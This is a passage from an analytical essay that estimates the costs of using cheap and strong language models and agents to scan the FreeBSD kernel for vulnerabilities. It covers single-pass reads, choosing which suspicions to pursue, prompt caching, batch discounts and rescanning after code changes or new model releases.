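These estimates could easily be too low. A single Astra read of the kernel would cost $7,200 instead of $2,800 if the model produced 2.9 output tokens per input token. The example agent run would have cost about $12 at Mythos Preview's April prices, assuming repeated input cost the usual tenth of the normal price. Scaling it up to the size of a $20 run would raise the Astra total to about $168,000.

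The strongest model may not be available for this work. Anthropic sends many of Fable 5.2's cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, and security teams have to apply for full access to its Mythos models.

Reading everything once was already cheap in March 2024, when the same job would have cost $87 at Claude 3 Haiku's prices, but it wouldn't have been very useful. Even Claude Sonnet 3.5, a later and larger model, never found Heelan's bug, and Mozilla's early experiments produced too many false reports. The main change for single-pass scans since then is that cheap models can now find some real bugs.

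### From choosing code to choosing suspicions

Skipping 95% of the kernel before a Luna read would save only about $33, which is hardly worth the risk of missing a bug, while skipping 95% of the Astra agent runs would save about $99,000. An auditor with $3,000 could read every file with Luna and then pay for about 1,000 Astra runs, enough to cover 3% of the files.

The first read also lets the auditor choose more specific targets. Before it, the auditor can only rank files by how dangerous they look. Afterwards, the auditor may suspect a particular buffer or permission check, and can ask an agent to test that suspicion instead of searching the whole file. Selection then means deciding which suspicions to pursue, as SonicWall and Revelio already do.

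As with Revelio, a bug that the cheap model doesn't flag never reaches the strong agent. Running the strong agent on a random sample of files without candidates would show how often this happens.

In the invented example, reviewing false reports adds a dollar to the expected cost of each clean unit. A Luna read adds only a tenth of a cent, so review accounts for nearly all the cost. An Astra agent run costs almost $3, so at the same false-report rate, inference costs almost three times as much as review. Inference's share will probably be even larger if the agent tests its findings before reporting them.

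An expensive scan can be worth paying for. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the stopping rule, that the agent finds half the bugs and each is worth $5,000. Astra runs then break even if about one file in 620 contains a bug, or 56 files in the FreeBSD kernel. At $20 per run, about 300 files would need to contain one. OpenAI validated 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, so a large kernel could plausibly contain enough bugs to justify running an agent on every file. Scanning the files that look safest may still cost more than it returns, and a volunteer project may not have $104,000, however good the return.

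### Caching and batch discounts

With prompt caching, the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less when the customer sends it again. The agent costs in the table include this discount. Without it, the Astra run would cost $21.40 instead of $2.98. Anthropic usually charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, but only a fortieth for Fable 5.2.

*FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the bill without reducing the number of tokens the model processes. The 35,000 agent runs would still process 89 billion input tokens. That would take about 37 hours at the highest limit OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, 40 million tokens a minute, and four months at the lowest paid limit. Both times assume that cached tokens count in full towards the limit.

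Caching saves little when a scan reads each file only once, but it makes rereading a file much cheaper. With Astra, storing text in the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.05 times. The input for ten passes over a file, perhaps one for each type of flaw, would therefore cost 1.7 times as much as the input for a single uncached pass, instead of ten times as much. This favours rereading selected code over scanning new code, although caching doesn't reduce the cost of output and the passes have to happen before the cache expires.

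Both companies halve their prices for batch jobs, where the customer submits many requests and waits for the answers. Batch jobs suit a single-pass scan, since no file depends on the result for another. At batch prices, the Luna read would cost $17 and the Astra read about $1,400. Anthropic also lets customers combine batch and cache discounts. In a September 2026 price list, cached input for Fable 5.1 cost $0.125 per million tokens with both discounts, an eightieth of the normal price.

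Batch discounts mostly help with the reads that are already cheap. Agents benefit less because each step depends on the one before. Anthropic doesn't offer the batch discount on its managed agent sessions. OpenAI takes 30% off some background requests if the customer accepts a wait of up to two hours, but 50 such requests in a row could take more than four days.

### Scanning the code again

Most code doesn't change between scans. If 1% of the FreeBSD files change in a week, running an Astra agent on all 350 would cost about $1,040. Doing this every week for a year would cost $54,000, about half the cost of one run on every file. A project might choose to run an agent on every changed file even if it can't afford to do so for all its old code. This is still a way of selecting targets, but it uses the date of the last edit instead of a guess about danger.

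Scanning only changed files can miss how a change affects older code. The 23-year-old Linux bug arose this way, when the kernel began to use an old buffer for longer replies. An agent starting from the later change would have had to trace it back to the buffer. Rescanning the functions that call each changed function, and those it calls, would help but could greatly increase the number of runs.

A better model is a reason to look at unchanged code again. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. If the newer model also finds everything the older one did, it would catch about half of the bugs the older one missed. The gain in a real audit could be smaller, particularly if the missed bugs are in code the agent never opens.

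Rescanning all the code with each new model would be expensive because releases are frequent. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026. Running an Astra-priced agent on every FreeBSD file after each of three releases would cost about $313,000, and many of the reports would repeat earlier ones.

If the cost of Astra's current ability falls by a factor of 3.22 each year, the $104,000 scan would cost about $32,000 after one year and $10,000 after two. Given the confidence interval on that rate, the cost after two years could be anywhere from $2,300 to $44,000. But by then an auditor may want a stronger model that costs as much as Astra does now, and waiting would leave any bugs in the code for two more years.

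A cheaper option is to keep the candidate bugs that earlier scans rejected or left unresolved and give them to each new model first. Checking a thousand would cost about $3,000 at Astra's price per run, or less if checking a candidate takes fewer steps than an open-ended search. This list omits bugs that earlier scans never flagged, so the auditor should also repeat the cheap read of every file.
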